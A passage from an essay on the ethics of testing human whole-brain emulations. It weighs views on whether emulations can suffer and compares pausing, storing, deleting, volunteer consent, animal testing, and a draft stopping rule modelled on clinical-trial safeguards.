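On some views of consciousness, an emulation whose activity resembled that of a terrified brain would not feel terror. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect each other, whatever program they are running. Two of its leading proponents, Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, conclude that an ordinary digital computer would experience almost nothing even while running a perfect emulation. But they think hardware whose circuits physically reproduced the brain's connections could be conscious. A team that accepted the theory would therefore have to reconsider the risk of suffering if it moved its emulation to such hardware.

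Biological views hold that consciousness depends on living tissue. John Searle argued that a simulated brain does not think, just as a simulated storm does not make anything wet. Eric Mandelbaum, whose argument Chomanski summarises, suggests that consciousness might depend on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, a model that left out those details might behave correctly without being conscious.

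In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that a sufficiently accurate emulation would be conscious. They reject integrated information theory because it allows consciousness to exist without the psychological functions that normally accompany it, and vice versa. They think a good theory should help explain why people talk about consciousness. An accurate emulation would say "I'm afraid" for the same internal reasons as its original, so it would be odd if fear contributed to the statement in the original but were absent in the emulation. This argument is serious but not decisive, because feelings could depend on living tissue even if talk about them doesn't.

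A team can act before settling the dispute over whether an emulation's terror is real. Even if it thinks the sceptics are 90% likely to be right, the remaining 10% chance is enough to justify a pause, though perhaps not years of expensive care.

Metzinger's ban would prevent these cases from arising, but it gives little guidance on an emulation that already exists. The table shows what the other positions seem to imply, though most entries are inferences from general principles.

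| Position | Seizing | Silent | Terrified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | Treat it as a patient having a seizure | Assume it may be aware, and care for it | Relieve the fear or pause |
| Birch | Pause unless there is good evidence that it feels nothing | Investigate while taking proportionate precautions | Pause unless there is a very strong reason to continue |
| Chomanski | Let an outsider sue the operator | Let an outsider sue the operator | Let it change operators if it is able to |
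| No digital simulation can feel | Correct the model | Correct or delete the model | Treat its reports of fear as output |

### Pausing

To pause an emulation, the computer stops calculating time steps and saves the state of every neuron and synapse. Any distress stops when the calculation stops, and the emulation can later continue from the same point and would not notice a gap.

An emulation that was terrified when the run stopped will still be terrified when the run resumes, so the team should resume only after making a change it has good reason to think will help. The team could instead restart from a state saved before the terror began, but the emulation would lose its memory of everything since. In Live Science, Sandberg calls such losses "partial deaths" and thinks they seem less bad than ordinary death. Losing a year of friendships and work would still be a serious harm, though the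 emulation might welcome losing ten terrifying seconds.

### Storing emulations that nobody can repair

BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes Sandberg's argument that it would be wrong to switch off a failed emulation if it would be wrong to let a biological patient in the same condition die. He worries that laboratories could end up with many emulation "patients" that need significant resources, contribute nothing to the technology and have no realistic chance of a cure.

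The expense depends mostly on whether the patients have to keep running, because running an emulation continuously would cost much more than storing it. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, so at 8 bytes per synapse, one saved state would take about 800 terabytes. If archive storage costs $1 per terabyte a month, storing each patient would cost nearly $10,000 a year, far less than most nursing homes charge.

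Bostrom and Shulman recommend saving the final states of today's most advanced AI systems so that people could later revive them and improve their lives. They suggest that about 0.1% of the running budget may be a reasonable amount to spend on this. If saving the full state costs too much, they would keep the starting model and all its inputs, from which a computer could recalculate the final state. This cheaper method is unsuitable for a distressed emulation because recalculating the final state means running the emulation through its distress again, and Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one.

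Storing a paused emulation is cheap, but it doesn't treat the symptoms. Scanning destroys the original brain, so if a fault comes from information that the scan missed, the team may never be able to repair it. Anyone who steals the stored file could also harm the emulation. Linssen and Koene imagine a computer virus that tortures emulations until someone pays a ransom.

### Deleting

Deleting an emulation removes the risk that it will be abused, but also any chance of repairing it. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson considers whether deleting an emulated brain would be murder. He suggests that emulations might have a different moral status from brains because people can back them up, while copying a brain exactly may be physically impossible. This difference could let society agree on rules for emulations without first deciding whether they are conscious.

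One such rule might permit deleting a copy as long as another remains. That would work fairly well for a one-minute test, because deletion destroys only a minute of memories if the team keeps the starting state. But the rule does nothing to prevent suffering, since a copy can be just as terrified when a backup exists. It also offers little guidance for an emulation that has lived for years since its last backup.

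Linssen and Koene compare deleting an emulation and its backups at its own request to euthanasia. A team should be slow to grant such a request because the wish to die could be a symptom, for example of too much simulated cortisol. Pausing the emulation gives the team as long as it needs to look for a fault. But if the team finds none, it would have to run the emulation again to ask whether the emulation still wants to die. Storing the emulation for ever would avoid having to ask, but it would override the only wish the emulation had expressed. The person being scanned should therefore say beforehand what the team ought to do in this situation.

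### What a volunteer can agree to

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) advises that the first volunteers have no brain injury or mental disorder. This would reduce the risk of copying an existing illness, but not the risk of introducing a new one. Scanning destroys the brain, so many volunteers will probably be people who are already dying. Some may feel they have nothing to lose, but their emulations might spend a long time in terror, which may be worse than the death they expected.

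*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving the dead or dying for possible revival. One respondent observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. But an emulation with errors, such as a badly reconstructed amygdala, might remember signing the consent form and still want the run to end.

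Philosophers disagree about a similar problem in dementia. Ronald Dworkin argued that the wishes people expressed while competent should govern their later care. Rebecca Dresser replied that the patient's present interests can matter more, especially if the patient no longer understands or shares those earlier wishes.

A reasonable compromise is to let the volunteer's instructions require the team to stop the emulation, but never require it to continue. For example, she could ask the team to pause at the first sign of fear, but could not commit her emulation to enduring it. If the emulation is a different person, she has no right to consent for it, and if it is still her, she is entitled to change her mind.

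Consent alone isn't enough to justify running an emulation. Bostrom and Shulman advise against creating minds that would probably be unhappy, even if those minds would be glad to exist. They worry about engineered consent and the exploitation of unusually compliant people. They also want the largest AI organisations to appoint someone to represent digital minds. Chomanski suggests that if emulation preserves personal identity, volunteers could hire a protection agency before the scan. Before a first test, the volunteer could similarly name an advocate from outside the laboratory and give them the power to pause any run.

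### Whether testing animals first reduces the harm

Testing animal emulations first would move some of the harm from people to animals. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg pointed out that virtual animals can replace laboratory animals only once the simulations are accurate, which will probably require experiments on real animals. For instance, researchers would have to frighten a real mouse to check a marker of fear in an emulated one. The emulated mouse could also suffer, and it could not consent or use an agreed stop signal.

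The total harm could still fall, because a bad time step or a faulty pause mechanism would show up in an emulated fly, which probably has less capacity for suffering than a person, if it has any. But some errors in human emulations would not appear in emulations of smaller brains. For example, a mouse emulation would not reveal split 100-millimetre axons or language loss, because mice have neither axons that long nor language.

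Animal tests can also give false reassurance. In a London trial in 2006, six volunteers received an antibody called TGN1412 at about one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six became critically ill within a day. They had received the drug about ten minutes apart, so all six had been given it before anyone recognised the danger. Researchers now usually give a risky new drug to one person and wait before giving it to others. A team should likewise run one copy of an emulation and study the recording before starting another, even if the animal tests went well.

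### Stopping rules in trials and animal research

In many clinical trials, an independent committee examines the results at planned intervals and can recommend stopping. Repeated checks increase the risk of a false alarm. If a committee tests a useless drug five times, with a 5% chance of error each time, it has about a 14% chance of seeing an apparent effect at least once. Committees therefore often require very strong evidence to stop a trial early for benefit, but may accept weaker evidence of harm, such as the excess deaths that ended the trial of rivastigmine for delirium.

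Many early cancer trials increase the dose in steps. Three patients take a low dose, and if none has a serious reaction, three more take a higher one. If one patient reacts, three more take the same dose. If two or more react, the researchers go no higher.

An emulation team could lengthen its runs in the same way, but three good runs would be weak evidence of safety. Even if 63% of runs caused distress, three in a row would go well about 5% of the time. Runs of one emulation also share its faults, so they provide less information than three different patients would.

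Animal researchers use humane endpoints, which are signs chosen in advance that mean they must treat an animal, end the procedure or kill the animal. A common one is the loss of 20% of body weight. One sign in one animal is enough, without any statistics. Killing is often the quickest way to end an animal's suffering, so researchers have a reason not to set the threshold too low. An emulation team can pause the emulation instead, so it can act on much weaker evidence.

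### A draft stopping rule

This draft combines a humane endpoint for each run with a rule for the whole series, modelled on those used in clinical trials. It covers the first waking runs of an emulated whole brain, with only one copy running at a time. The thresholds are illustrative, and any trigger pauses the run.

| Trigger | Where it would err |
|---|---|
| The emulation gives the agreed stop signal, aloud or in its motor cortex | A stray burst of activity could imitate the signal, and a confused emulation might forget it |
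| Activity in the amygdala and brainstem matches the original's during fear for one second | Ordinary surprise could look like fear, and a badly reconstructed amygdala could hide it |
| Rhythmic firing spreads between regions for two seconds | Some healthy rhythms spread, and some seizures stay in one place |
| Activity looks awake, but the emulation does not respond within ten seconds of a question | A slow or deaf emulation would trigger it, and an aware one whose activity looked asleep would not |
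| A simulated body signal, such as carbon dioxide, leaves the original's normal range | A harmless fluctuation could trigger it, and the model may lack the signal that matters |
| The monitoring system fails | The emulation may be perfectly well |
| Sixty simulated seconds have passed | The emulation may be content and want to continue |

If a run paused before its time limit, the team would study the recordings and would not start another whole-brain run until it had found and corrected the likely cause. If the same trigger occurred again, an independent committee that included the volunteer's advocate would decide whether to end the series. The team could double the time limit after ten runs without an early pause. No trigger would lead automatically to deletion.

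The computer has to apply the rule itself because people may react too slowly. Ars Technica notes that emulations could run a million times faster than a biological brain. At that speed, an operator who took five seconds to press a button would leave the emulation in distress for 58 days of its own time. Early emulations will probably run slower than real time, but the team shouldn't depend on that.

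False alarms would be common. If each of the six triggers other than the time limit had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm per run, 11% of healthy runs would stop early. Over ten healthy runs, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 70%. A healthy emulation would lose nothing from a pause if the team later resumed it, but the delays would put pressure on the team to loosen the thresholds. Only the committee should be able to change the thresholds, and only between runs.

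The fear trigger would cause the most argument because even a perfect emulation of a healthy person might well be frightened to wake up as software, and the rule could then stop every run. To reduce this fear, the team could prepare the original person beforehand and begin each run with a calm explanation. If the team raised the threshold instead, runs would also continue through more of the fear that faults cause.

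The rule would miss an emulation that felt numb or hopeless without showing the activity of fear or a seizure. It could also miss a kind of distress the original had never felt, because the team would have no recording to compare it with. Only the time limit would protect an emulation in either state, so the first runs should be short even if everything seems to be going well.
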